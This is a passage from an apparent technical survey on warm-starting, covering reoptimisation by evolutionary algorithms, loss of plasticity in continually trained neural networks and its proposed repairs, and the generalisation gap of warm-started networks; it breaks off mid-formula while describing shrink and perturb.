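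Let δ be the distance from the old solution to the nearest string that scores as well on the new problem as the old solution did on the old one. On LeadingOnes, if the old solution was optimal, δ is the number of target bits that changed. The user chooses γ in advance, ideally as an upper limit on δ. If γ is at least δ − 1, the expected number of evaluations is at most

2e(γ + 1)δn.

The proof considers the stored solutions in order of their distance from the old solution. Suppose two target bits have changed. The best string at distance 1 is the old solution with the earlier of the two bits corrected, and correcting the other bit turns this string into the new target. At each stage, the algorithm picks the right stored solution with a probability of at least 1/(2(γ + 1)) and flips only the right bit with a probability of at least 1/(en). Each of the δ stages therefore takes at most 2e(γ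 + 1)n evaluations on average. Losing the tail of the best solution overall no longer matters, because the stored strings keep the old tail.

With n = 1,000 and γ = δ = 1, the bound is about 10,900 evaluations. The ordinary algorithm has an upper bound of ½en², or about 1.36 million. Both figures are upper bounds, but the estimate of 500,000 above also implies an average saving of at least 97%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the change grows. If γ = δ, the bound increases roughly with the square of δ, and for n = 1,000 it exceeds the ordinary algorithm's bound once 16 bits have changed. Setting γ too high also wastes evaluations on irrelevant distances. With γ = 100 and a single changed bit, the bound is about 549,000.

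Choosing too small a γ is worse. Doerr and colleagues show that if δ is at least γ + 2, the expected time from some old solutions is again of order n² (for γ up to about n/4). For example, suppose γ = 1 and the first three target bits have changed. Once the best solution overall has all three right, the old solution and the string stored at distance 1 are both at least two bits away from matching its score. Mutation must flip those bits together, which has a probability of at most about 1/n² per attempt. The best solution overall loses its tail as before. The algorithm still has a guarantee of 2en² in this case, four times the ordinary bound.

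The same method works on two less artificial problems. One is to choose the most valuable items after the maximum number allowed changes by δ. The other is to find the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network (a minimum spanning tree) after δ links appear or disappear. In both cases, the repaired algorithm takes on the order of γδn evaluations, provided γ is large enough.

### Frequent changes

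These bounds assume that the problem changes once and then stays fixed. Bulanova, Buzdalova and Doerr (2022) tested repeated changes in *Fast Re-Optimization of LeadingOnes with Frequent Changes*. They used strings of 100 and 200 bits and flipped 3, 5 or 10 random target bits every 500 to 10,000 evaluations. They set γ to the true number of changed bits and turned the repair off whenever the search regained its previous best score.

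The repaired algorithm led immediately after a change, but the ordinary algorithm eventually overtook it. When 10 of 100 bits changed every 3,000 evaluations or more, the ordinary algorithm had the better average score. One reason is that the repaired algorithm spends half its evaluations around the other stored solutions, even after the best solution overall has become the more useful starting point. With 200 bits, where the same number of changes affects a smaller share of the string, the repaired algorithm did better in every setting for which average scores were plotted.

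Bulanova and colleagues then made the balance change over time. Their modified version begins by mutating only the solutions near the old one, and steadily raises the probability of mutating the current best until it behaves like the ordinary algorithm. This shift should be slower when the environment changes less often. The modified version had the best average scores of the three algorithms with 100 bits, although its advantage was almost negligible when 10 bits changed. None of the three reliably found the optimum with 200 bits, and all of them stopped improving when changes were too frequent.

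### Losing a target that moves

In *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima* (Dang, Jansen and Lehre, 2016), the search begins at an optimal solution and must stay optimal as the target moves. The test problem, the Moving Hamming Ball, gives 1 point to every bit string within r bits of a target and 0 to all others. From time to time, the target jumps to a random string ℓ bits away. The radius r and the average time between jumps both grow in proportion to the string length n.

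A single individual loses the target in two stages. First, it drifts outwards. All strings in the ball have the same score, so the (1+1) algorithm accepts any change that keeps the individual inside. Near the centre, almost any flip leads outwards, so the individual soon spends much of its time at the edge. Then the target's next jump can leave it outside. If n = 1,000, r = 100 and the target moves by one bit, a string exactly at the edge ends up outside with probability 0.9.

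Outside the ball, every string scores 0, so the algorithm accepts every child. A string with 101 wrong bits has 899 correct bits, so a random flip is about nine times as likely to take it further away as to bring it back. The individual may return by luck at first, but otherwise it drifts towards a distance of about 500, typical of a random string. The chance that a random string lies within 100 bits of the target is less than one in 10¹⁶⁰. Dang and colleagues prove that, if r is less than about 0.155n, the (1+1) algorithm spends an exponentially small share of its time at optimal solutions.

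A population can avoid this outcome without any explicit mechanism for maintaining diversity. The proof covers an algorithm in which each generation consists entirely of mutated copies of selected parents. Parents can be selected by tournament, which draws k members at random and copies the fittest. With r = 0.1n and one-bit jumps, the proof requires k to be slightly above 30.

Suppose k is 40 and only 0.5% of the population is inside the ball. A tournament has an 18% chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) of including at least one of these optimal members, in which case it selects one as the parent. By the proof's conservative estimate, the parent's mutated copy has at least a 1/30 chance of being inside the ball after the next jump. At least about 0.6% of the children are therefore optimal, up from 0.5% in the previous generation. Many lineages fall out of the ball, but selection replaces them with copies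 of those that stay inside.

The population has to be large enough that chance is unlikely to wipe out this small optimal group. In the proof, the population size grows in proportion to n, and the probability of losing the target falls exponentially. But a larger population takes longer to evaluate, and if it is too large, the target will jump several times within a generation. The proof requires the whole population to start inside the ball, so it does not show that a population could find the target again after losing it.

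### How far the proofs carry

Both failures depend on a detail of the (1+1) algorithm, which is that it accepts a child with the same score as its parent. If it accepted only strict improvements, the LeadingOnes tail would change only in mutations that also correct a wrong bit. Let C(x) be the expected time to finish when the only error is a fraction x of the way along the string. Since each correction can introduce new errors further right,

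C(x) = n·eˣ + ∫ C(y) dy,

with the integral from x to 1. The solution gives C(0) = ½(1 + e²)n, or about 4.2n. With 1,000 bits, a change to the first bit would then take about 4,200 evaluations to repair instead of 860,000.

Rejecting ties would also help a single individual in the Moving Hamming Ball. It would stay still inside the ball, and if a jump left it one bit outside, it would need about 27 children on average to get back in under the settings above. A population is therefore essential on this problem only if the single individual accepts ties. However, a search that rejects ties cannot cross a flat region too wide for a single mutation.

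Whether a nearby starting point saves time also depends on the shape of the problem. In LeadingOnes, bits after the first error don't affect the score. Doerr and colleagues note that real problems often have to be solved in a similar sequence, and cite shortest-path problems as examples. But if the score is the number of correct bits, a mutation that damages later bits lowers the score and the algorithm rejects it. With this score, the (1+1) algorithm needs at most about en evaluations after one target bit changes, or 2,700 for 1,000 bits, compared with about en ln n, or 19,000, from a random start.

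In item selection, how much a warm start helps depends on how much the items differ in value. If all items are equally valuable and the limit rises by one, adding any unused item restores the optimum, so the expected time does not grow with n, provided the unused items are a fixed share of the total. If each item is worth twice as much as the next, only one particular item restores the optimum, and the expected time grows at least in proportion to n.

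A mutation rate that is too high can drive the search away from a good solution, even when every bit affects the fitness. In *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments*, Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi (2026) study problems whose optimum stays fixed while the importance of each bit changes every generation. The weights for correct bits are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, assigned in a new random order each time. If the algorithm flips each bit with probability χ/n, it finds the optimum in about n log n evaluations when χ is below roughly 1.59, but needs exponential time above that. At χ = 3, it gets stuck with about 73% of the bits correct. Above the threshold, a search near the optimum moves away from it on average, so it would also lose a warm start there. When the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold rises to about 2.77.

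Larger populations do not always help either. According to Hasebe and colleagues, earlier work found that moderately large populations raise the threshold near the optimum in the doubling-weights problem. But on some fixed problems, large populations without recombination take exponential time even at very low mutation rates.

A parameter that has no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so plain gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Neural networks trained by gradient descent therefore do not lose information in quite the same way as LeadingOnes strings.

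### Swarms of mutating models

The theorems in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (Kruijssen, 2026) concern the regret of prediction models in an environment that jumps at random times. Regret is the total amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model at each moment. Because the jumps are independent of all earlier data, no model trained on that data can anticipate them. Each jump adds some loss on average, so regret grows in proportion to time. This applies equally to a model that continues from its old parameters and to one retrained from scratch, so it does not show that a warm start is worse.

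Kruijssen then considers the unchanged model together with a swarm of copies whose parameters accumulate random changes. Immediately after a jump, the best member of the swarm has a lower expected loss than the unchanged model alone, and its excess loss approaches zero as the number of copies goes to infinity. Kruijssen describes this as breaking the linear regret bound, but for any finite swarm the bound is still linear, with a smaller slope.

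The result assumes that the loss is bounded and that mutations can reach every region of the parameter space with some probability. It is also about the swarm member that turns out best in hindsight. Someone using the swarm has to choose or combine its members based on past data, so the resulting prediction is subject to the same limit as predictions from any other model trained on that data.

Kruijssen's experiments used swarms of 32 linear regression models with four parameters each. The mutated models were worse on average in 88% of time steps, but the best of them beat the best unmutated model at 70 of 88 jumps. The mutated swarm's combined prediction, which weighted the models by their recent performance, also had a lower average error. The advantage was greatest when the parameters mutated at about the same rate as the environment changed.

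Two features of the experiments favour the mutated swarm. The best model at each jump is the one closest to a single noisy observation, and a more scattered group is more likely to match the noise by luck. The best mutated model's error was below the average noise level at 69% of jumps, compared with 35% for the best unmutated model. The unmutated models were also at a disadvantage because Kruijssen retrained them on the entire history, including data from environments that no longer existed.

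The number of parameters is a larger obstacle to using this method on neural networks, which the experiments did not include. The chance of landing near the new optimum shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters, as it does with uniform sampling. Kruijssen suggests concentrating mutations on the directions that most affect a model's predictions, which would help if only a few directions matter.

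## Loss of plasticity in trained neural networks

When minimizing a convex function, the starting point matters only through its distance from the optimum. In a neural network, the starting weights also determine which gradients the network can produce, so training can fail even when it starts close to a good solution.

The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·max(0, wx + b). The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative values into zero. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the new task is to output x itself, so v = 1, w = 1, b = 0 is a perfect solution. A network that starts at w = 2, with v and b already correct, is at distance 1 from this solution. It outputs 2x, and gradient descent reduces w. A network that starts at b = −1, with v and w correct, is also at distance 1. But x − 1 is negative for every input, so the unit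 outputs zero, and small changes to the weights don't change that. The gradients for v, w and b are therefore all zero, and gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

### Measuring trainability and generalisation

Researchers usually study both parts of plasticity, trainability and generalisation, by training one network on a long sequence of tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, a falling score means the network is learning less well than before. If the tasks get harder, researchers have to compare the network with a new one trained on the same task.

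Accuracy on unseen images reflects both trainability and generalization. Training accuracy on images with random labels reflects only trainability, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to other images.

Another approach is to copy the network during training and train the copy on a held-out probe task, as *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) does. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, score such a test by the k-step gain,

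G = (L₀ − L_k)/L₀,

where L₀ is the loss on the probe task at the start and L_k is the expected loss after k training steps. A fall from 2 to 1 and a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 both give a gain of 0.5, so a network that starts with a low loss is not at a disadvantage.

### Evidence from long task sequences

Psychology papers described loss of plasticity around 2000, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) made it widely known. Its Continual ImageNet benchmark trains a network to distinguish pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 classes give about half a million possible tasks. For each task, the network passed 250 times through 1,200 small training images and then classified 200 others. Its accuracy was up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was close to that of a linear classifier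 or below it, depending on the learning rate.

In a second experiment, a network learned to classify images from CIFAR-100, starting with five classes and adding five at a time until it had all 100. At first it did better than a new network trained on the same classes, so the warm start helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. The network had kept training on the old classes, which largely ruled out forgetting as the cause.

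They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million time steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, performed well until the first change, then performed worse after each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. The data an agent learns from change as its behaviour changes, so its network can face a changing problem even in a fixed environment.

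The pattern also appeared on Permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. Networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity, but even those with 10,000 lost some. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether increasing the size of language models prevents this loss.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used hidden units with new random ones throughout training. It scores each unit by a running average of |h| Σ|w_k|, where h is the unit's output and the w_k are its outgoing weights. A new unit starts with random incoming weights and with outgoing weights of zero, so adding it does not change the network's output. The algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit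 in the last 512-unit layer every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline in both image experiments. With a small penalty on large weights added, performance also declined little or not at all in the robot experiment with changing friction.

### Units that are always off or always on

The zero gradient in the one-unit example can occur at any ReLU unit in a network. A unit with input z = w·x + b, where x now stands for all the signals from the previous layer, has output h = max(0, z). If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to h, the gradient for the incoming weights on one training example is δx when z is positive and zero when z is negative. If z is negative for every example, the total gradient for the incoming weights is zero, and so are the gradients for the outgoing weights, because they are proportional to h. Under gradient descent on the task alone, the unit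 can then recover only if its inputs change, because earlier layers change or new data arrive.

Researchers call such a unit dead. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a broader term, dormant, for units whose average output is very small compared with the rest of their layer. In Dohare and colleagues' Permuted MNIST experiment, up to 25% of units had died after 800 tasks.

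Many units die just after a task changes. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST digits and then reshuffled the labels. At first, training mainly reduced the network's confidence in its old answers. The errors were large, so the updates were too, and they tended to push a unit's input in the same direction for all examples at once. The number of dead units jumped. Later, as the network learned the new labels, the gradients became more varied and some units recovered.

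The same shifts can leave a unit active for every example. Gradients still flow through it, but it has become a linear function of its inputs, so a network with many such units can represent fewer functions.

*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) tracks both problems using the firing rate, the fraction p of inputs for which a unit is on. The unit's on/off state carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about the input. This is 1 bit at a firing rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. On Continual ImageNet, as a standard network's accuracy declined, most of its firing rates fell towards zero, mainly in the later layers.

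A leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs, so it cannot die completely. Networks with leaky ReLUs still lost plasticity in experiments by both Lyle et al. and Dohare et al., so dead units cannot be the whole explanation.

### Large weights and saturation

Weights often grow during long training. When weights are large, the loss surface tends to curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. The learning rate must be small enough to avoid overshooting in the sharpest direction, which makes progress slow along the flatter ones.

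Normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's signals to a standard size, also slow learning as the weights grow. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by a constant leaves its output unchanged, so only their direction matters. If the weight vector doubles in length, its gradient halves and a step of a given size turns it half as far, so its direction changes a quarter as fast at the same learning rate. Lyle and colleagues found that networks with normalisation layers got steadily worse at new tasks as their weights grew.

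Large weights can also saturate units by pushing them to the flat ends of their activation function. A sigmoid unit, whose output s lies between 0 and 1, multiplies the gradients it passes back by s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when s = 0.5 but about 0.001 when s = 0.999, so learning through the unit slows by a factor of about 250.

Saturation at the output of a classifier instead makes the loss jump when the correct class changes. If a network has learned to give one class a probability of 0.999, the new correct class has a probability of at most 0.001. The loss is then at least −ln 0.001 = 6.9, compared with 0.69 for a network that gives the new correct class a probability of 0.5. This jump produces the large early updates that turn units off.

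Large numerical targets can cause a similar loss of plasticity, even if the task stays the same throughout the first round of training. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers from MNIST images, with the same constant added to every target, and then trained them on new random targets. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks learned the new targets, even when these were centred on zero. Their analysis suggests that the networks represent the constant along one feature direction that is much larger than the others.

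This matters in reinforcement learning, where networks often predict total future reward. If the reward is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the target approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In one such task, Lyle and colleagues had the network predict probabilities over a grid of possible values instead of a single number, and this change appeared to remove the problem completely.

### Outdated optimiser averages

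Most deep reinforcement learning uses the optimiser Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by about ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. With the usual settings, m reflects roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000, so v takes much longer to adjust when the task changes.

Suppose a network is trained with Adam, and its gradients had shrunk almost to zero on the old task and then jump to a constant value on the new one. After t steps on the new task, the step size is η(1 − 0.9ᵗ)/√(1 − 0.999ᵗ), where η is the learning rate. It peaks at about 6.6 times its normal value after 12 steps, when the network's errors are still large. If the new gradients are instead a hundred times smaller than the old ones, then √v, the running root-mean-square gradient that Adam divides by, is far too large. Once m, the running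 average of the gradients, has adjusted, the step size is about a hundredth of its normal value, and it takes about 8,100 steps to reach half that value.

In Dohare and colleagues' Permuted MNIST experiment, Adam with its default averaging settings severely lost plasticity, and the share of dead units soon reached about 60%. Tuning Adam for the robot with changing friction helped considerably, but performance still declined after later changes, so outdated averages explain at most part of that decline.

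*SingularClip* (2026) lists partial resets of the optimiser's averages among the proposed remedies. A reset leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so it doesn't directly erase what the network has learned. But it cannot revive a dead unit, because the unit's gradient is still zero. A full reset should also include Adam's step counter, which is used to correct for averages that start at zero. Without that correction, the first step is about 3.2 times the normal size (0.1/√0.001).

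### How a few directions come to dominate

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table of how training on one input affects the predictions for others. If g_i is the gradient of the network's output on input i with respect to all its weights, the entry for inputs i and j is

K_ij = g_i · g_j.

A large positive entry means that a step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. For a squared-error loss, a small gradient step changes the list of errors r to

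r ← (I − ηK)r,

as long as K itself stays about the same. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that shrinks by its own factor, 1 − ηλ per step, where λ is the eigenvalue.

For example, if two inputs have gradients of length 1 and cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c for a shared error and 1 − c for opposite errors. An error is shared when both outputs are too high or too low by the same amount, and errors are opposite when one output is too high and the other is too low by that amount. The table shows how many steps it takes to remove 99% of each error at a learning rate of 0.5.

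| Similarity c | Steps for a shared error | Steps for opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 919 |

When the gradients are nearly parallel, the network can quickly move both outputs in the same direction but can hardly move them apart. Raising the learning rate does not help much, because the error shared by both outputs grows with every step once the rate exceeds 2/1.99, or about 1.

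Lyle and colleagues computed the NTK for batches of 64 inputs in networks that had lost plasticity in different ways. One had trained on large targets, another had accumulated dead units, and a third had memorised successive sets of random labels with leaky ReLUs. In all three, the gradients for different inputs were more aligned than in a new network.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, use the eigenvalues to determine when a network has too little time to learn a task. For an error to shrink to a fraction γ of its size within n steps, its eigenvalue must be at least

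(1 − γ^(1/n))/η.

With 100 steps, a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 1%, the threshold is 0.09. The slow eigenvalue in the last row of the table is 0.01, so a task that depends on the difference between those two inputs would fail.

This is closely related to losing curvature directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. Prakash and colleagues show that a standard approximation to the Hessian has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a weighted version of the NTK. On Continual ImageNet, a standard network had many directions with usable curvature at the start of task 50, but only a few by task 300. Networks that had more such directions at the start of a task tended to reach higher accuracy on it.

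They also prove that shuffling the pixels in Permuted MNIST does not change the NTK of an infinitely wide random network whose units have fixed on/off patterns. The shuffled tasks are therefore equally easy for a new network of this kind, which suggests that earlier training causes the decline.

Feature rank measures a similar loss in a layer's outputs. The singular values of the output matrix give the strengths of its independent directions. If p_k is the k-th singular value's share of their sum, the effective rank is exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k). Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. A low rank may be enough for the task just learned, but it leaves few distinct features for the next one.

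### Separating symptoms from causes

Dead units, growing weights and falling rank often accompany loss of plasticity, but they may not cause it. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested weight norm, feature rank and the number of dead units as possible causes, with largely negative results. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lost more plasticity than ordinary networks, even though they had weights of similar size, similar ranks and similar numbers of dead units.

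Lyle and colleagues conclude that no single property explains every case of plasticity loss. They describe several independent mechanisms, so a network protected from one can still lose plasticity through another. A mechanism can also cause plasticity loss without correlating closely with its severity. For example, growing weights can saturate a network's units, after which the gradients vanish and the weights stop growing.

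Robine and colleagues found the reverse of the expected relationship between dormant units and weight size. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the two methods with the most dormant units ended with the smallest weights, and the two with the fewest ended with the largest. They attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, because a dormant unit receives no gradient to counteract it.

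Prakash and colleagues argue that these seemingly separate problems are all forms of one problem, the loss of curvature directions. This conflicts less with Lyle and colleagues' conclusion than it may seem, because independent mechanisms can damage the neural tangent kernel in similar ways. It is harder to determine whether a summary of that damage, such as a rank, can predict how well a network will learn.

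Wang and colleagues prove that a network can be unable to learn a new task even when its hidden layer has a high effective rank. In one artificial example with 100 inputs, the effective rank is 98 out of a possible 100. The new task requires outputs of 1 and −1 on two of the inputs and 0 on the rest. All the outgoing weights are zero, so the network is already correct on 98 inputs, but no hidden unit responds to the other two. Every gradient is therefore zero, and the network can never learn the task. A sufficiently wide random network would very probably remove almost all of the loss in one step.

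They propose a measure that uses the new task's labels, called optimisation readiness:

OR = (‖g‖²/L) × ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + V).

Here g is the average gradient on the new task, L is the current loss and V is the variance of the gradient across small batches. The first factor is large when the gradient is strong relative to the loss, and the second when it is strong relative to the noise. They prove that, for a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, the one-step gain is at least a fixed multiple of OR.

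To test it, they saved small networks at many points during long task sequences and compared them in pairs. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the network with the larger 100-step gain; guessing would be right half the time. Slowly-Changing Regression is a prediction task in which one input bit flips at regular intervals.

| Measure | Slowly-Changing Regression (%) | Permuted MNIST (%) |
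|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 97.7 | 89.9 |
| Effective rank of features | 70.4 | 87.3 |
| NTK rank | 77.9 | not tested |
| Hessian rank | 74.6 | 71.7 |
| Share of active units | 67.9 | 39.1 |

On Permuted MNIST, using the number of active units to predict which network would learn better was wrong more often than right. Optimisation readiness was the best predictor on both tasks, but it is nearly a direct measurement of the first training step, so it can predict slow learning without identifying the cause. The networks' gains rose over the first tasks before declining, so random initialisation was not the most trainable state.

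### Repairs as tests of the causes

If a proposed cause is correct, removing it should restore learning. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon* introduces ReDo, which periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. In reinforcement learning, this greatly reduced the number of dormant units and improved the agents' performance.

Later tests of ReDo were less favourable. On Continual ImageNet, Robine and colleagues found that it largely eliminated dead units, but many units then stayed active for almost every input, and accuracy was lower than with the other repairs. On CIFAR-100, ReDo ended with more dormant units than ordinary continued training (62.3% versus 50.0%) and lower accuracy. Resetting units does not remove the cause of their dormancy, so they can become dormant again.

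The choice of units to reset also matters. In *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), a study of teams of reinforcement learning agents, ReDo worked better when it reset the units the paper classes as stagnant instead of the dormant ones.

Resets can also erase knowledge. A unit that is silent on the current data may still respond to data from an earlier task. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) warn in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* that resetting such a unit may worsen forgetting if the old features become useful again. Continual backpropagation has a similar weakness because its score reflects recent use.

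#### Penalties on the weights

L2 regularisation pulls weights towards zero. On Permuted MNIST, Dohare and colleagues found that it stopped the weights from growing and reduced the loss of plasticity, but units continued to die and the effective rank continued to fall, so weight growth was only part of the problem. Shrink and perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds random noise to them, almost completely prevented the decline in plasticity.

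L2 Init instead pulls the weights towards their initial values θ₀, with the penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖². In Robine and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, it was the most accurate of the older methods and kept firing rates near 50%. On Continual ImageNet, it also raised accuracy, but some units still became inactive.

The penalty also gradually erases what the network learned earlier. Even when a weight has no effect on the current loss, the penalty multiplies its distance from its initial value by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, this halves the distance in about 35,000 steps. Rosseau and colleagues add that the penalty may limit what the network can learn if good solutions lie far from its initial weights.

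#### Normalisation and firing rates

Layer normalisation gives the inputs to a layer's units a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each example, which makes it harder for all of them to drift to one side of zero. Lyle and colleagues combined it with L2 regularisation to control both drifting inputs and growing weights. Across 20 tasks based on CIFAR-10, accuracy tended to rise instead of fall. Neither method alone was enough in every case, as they would expect if the two mechanisms are independent. In reinforcement learning, however, L2 regularisation interfered with learning, while layer normalisation alone gave modest improvements on Atari games.

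Robine and colleagues tested firing rates more directly. Their method, load balancing, adds an offset to each unit's input and adjusts it until the unit is on for about half of the examples. On Continual ImageNet, adding load balancing to a network with batch normalisation and L2 regularisation improved accuracy by about one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the continually trained network did better than networks trained from scratch.

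The best result on Continual ImageNet came from layer normalisation without its usual learned scale and shift, combined with L2 regularisation. Firing rates in that network ranged from 0% to 100%, and forcing them all to 50% lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. So although balanced firing rates can help, they are not necessary for high plasticity.

#### Controlling how layers stretch signals

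The singular values σ_i of a weight matrix show how much it stretches or shrinks signals in different directions. Spectral regularisation keeps only the largest value near 1. Rosseau and colleagues keep them all near 1 with the penalty

Σ(σ_i² − 1)².

Controlling only the mean square of a layer's singular values does not keep every signal near its original size. A layer with singular values of 1.4 and 0.2 has the same mean square as one with values of 1 and 1. But after three layers of the first kind with their directions aligned, one signal is 2.7 times its original size and the other is 0.008 times its original size.

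This penalty can also revive dead units. It acts on the weights directly, so a dead unit's weights still change unless they have length 1 and are perpendicular to those of the other units. As the active units learn, the penalty rotates the dead unit's weights, which may make the unit respond to some inputs again. Rosseau and colleagues observed such revivals. Their methods matched or beat the alternatives on tasks that included 200 successive sets of random labels and a repeating cycle of four small video games. The penalty added a few per cent to training time. But rotating a dead unit can overwrite what it learned earlier, and the paper focuses on new learning rather than retention.

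#### Results across benchmarks

Prakash and colleagues compared several repairs on the same four benchmarks. Their own method combines L2 regularisation with a reward for high effective rank. The table shows on which benchmarks each repair maintained plasticity.

| Repair | Permuted MNIST | Continual ImageNet | CIFAR-100, growing classes | Robot with changing friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | yes | no | yes | yes |
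| Effective-rank reward | no | no | no | no |
| Both together | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continual backpropagation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Layer normalisation with L2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Spectral regularisation | yes | yes | no | yes |

Raising the rank alone never worked, so low rank cannot be the only cause. Several of these results contradict those of Dohare and colleagues, who found that L2 regularisation maintained plasticity on Continual ImageNet and that continual backpropagation did so on CIFAR-100. Robine and colleagues also found that continual backpropagation roughly matched new networks on CIFAR-100. Whether a repair works therefore depends on details of the network and its tuning as well as on the cause it targets.

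These benchmarks provide little evidence of how much earlier knowledge a method loses. Permuted MNIST and Continual ImageNet measure performance only on the current task, and in the CIFAR-100 experiment the network continues to train on its old classes. A method could erase everything learned from earlier tasks and still score well on the first two.

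## Faster training but weaker generalisation in warm-started networks

Even a network that keeps its trainability can do worse on unseen data after a warm start than one trained from scratch. Ash and Adams drew attention to this generalisation gap with an experiment in which they randomly split a set of training images into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it converged, and then continued training it on both halves. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialised network on all the images from the start.

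They tried an 18-layer convolutional network (a ResNet), a three-layer fully connected network and logistic regression, and trained each with both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The table shows some of the accuracies on held-out images, including those of the networks trained on only half the data.

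| Data, model and optimiser | Half the data (%) | Warm start, all data (%) | Fresh start, all data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, SGD | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, Adam | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Adam | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| SVHN, ResNet, Adam | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| SVHN, three-layer network, Adam | 67.5 | 69.4 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression, SGD | 37.9 | 39.6 | 40.5 |

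The extra data helped the warm-started networks, but often much less than it helped networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet first trained on half the images gained 3.5 percentage points of accuracy when the other half was added, while a ResNet trained from scratch on all the images scored 9.9 points higher than the one trained on half. On SVHN with Adam, the warm-started ResNet was almost as accurate as the one trained from scratch, but the three-layer network lost 7.3 points. Logistic regression, which is convex, never lost more than a point.

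A warm-started network can generalise worse even when it trains faster. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a warm-started ResNet took 13.6 minutes to fit the full dataset, while a fresh one took 34.0 minutes. Both fitted the training images about equally well, but the warm-started network averaged 50.8% accuracy on held-out images and the fresh one averaged 55.2%.

Lost trainability explains little of the generalisation gap. *DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) found no dead units in ResNets that had a clear gap. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested four methods that protect trainability, including ReDo. All four made the training loss fall faster, but none improved accuracy on unseen images.

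When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and trained to convergence after each addition, the warm-started network fell further behind the one trained from scratch as the data accumulated. They saw a similar gap in a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

### Tuning away the gap

A higher learning rate or smaller batches might help a network leave its old solution. Ash and Adams tried every combination of three learning rates and four batch sizes, and let the settings differ between the two rounds of training. Some warm-started ResNets generalised as well as fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, even without counting the time spent on the first half of the data. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so the successful settings had largely undone the warm start.

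Penalising large weights did not solve the problem either. The strongest L2 penalty tested raised accuracy to 72.7% for fresh starts and 63.9% for warm starts, a gap of almost nine points.

Stopping the first round of training early did not prevent the loss of accuracy. Ash and Adams saved a ResNet after every five epochs (passes through the data) on half of CIFAR-10, then trained each saved version on the full dataset. Even a few epochs on the first half lowered the final accuracy.

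Shin and colleagues later found that, in their version of the test, earlier training did no harm until the network classified about half of its first training images correctly. On ImageNet, 30 epochs of earlier training were harmless, but accuracy declined noticeably beyond 50. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because a network saved after five epochs could already be past the harmless stage. A deployed model will almost always be past it.

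### New examples with much larger gradients

Ash and Adams suggest that the gap comes partly from an imbalance between old and new examples. A trained network already classifies the old images correctly and confidently, so their loss and gradients are near zero. The new images produce much larger gradients and dominate the updates. A randomly initialised network has no such imbalance because all the images are new to it.

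Their remedy, shrink and perturb, reduces this imbalance before training resumes. It changes every weight θ by

θ ← λθ + p,

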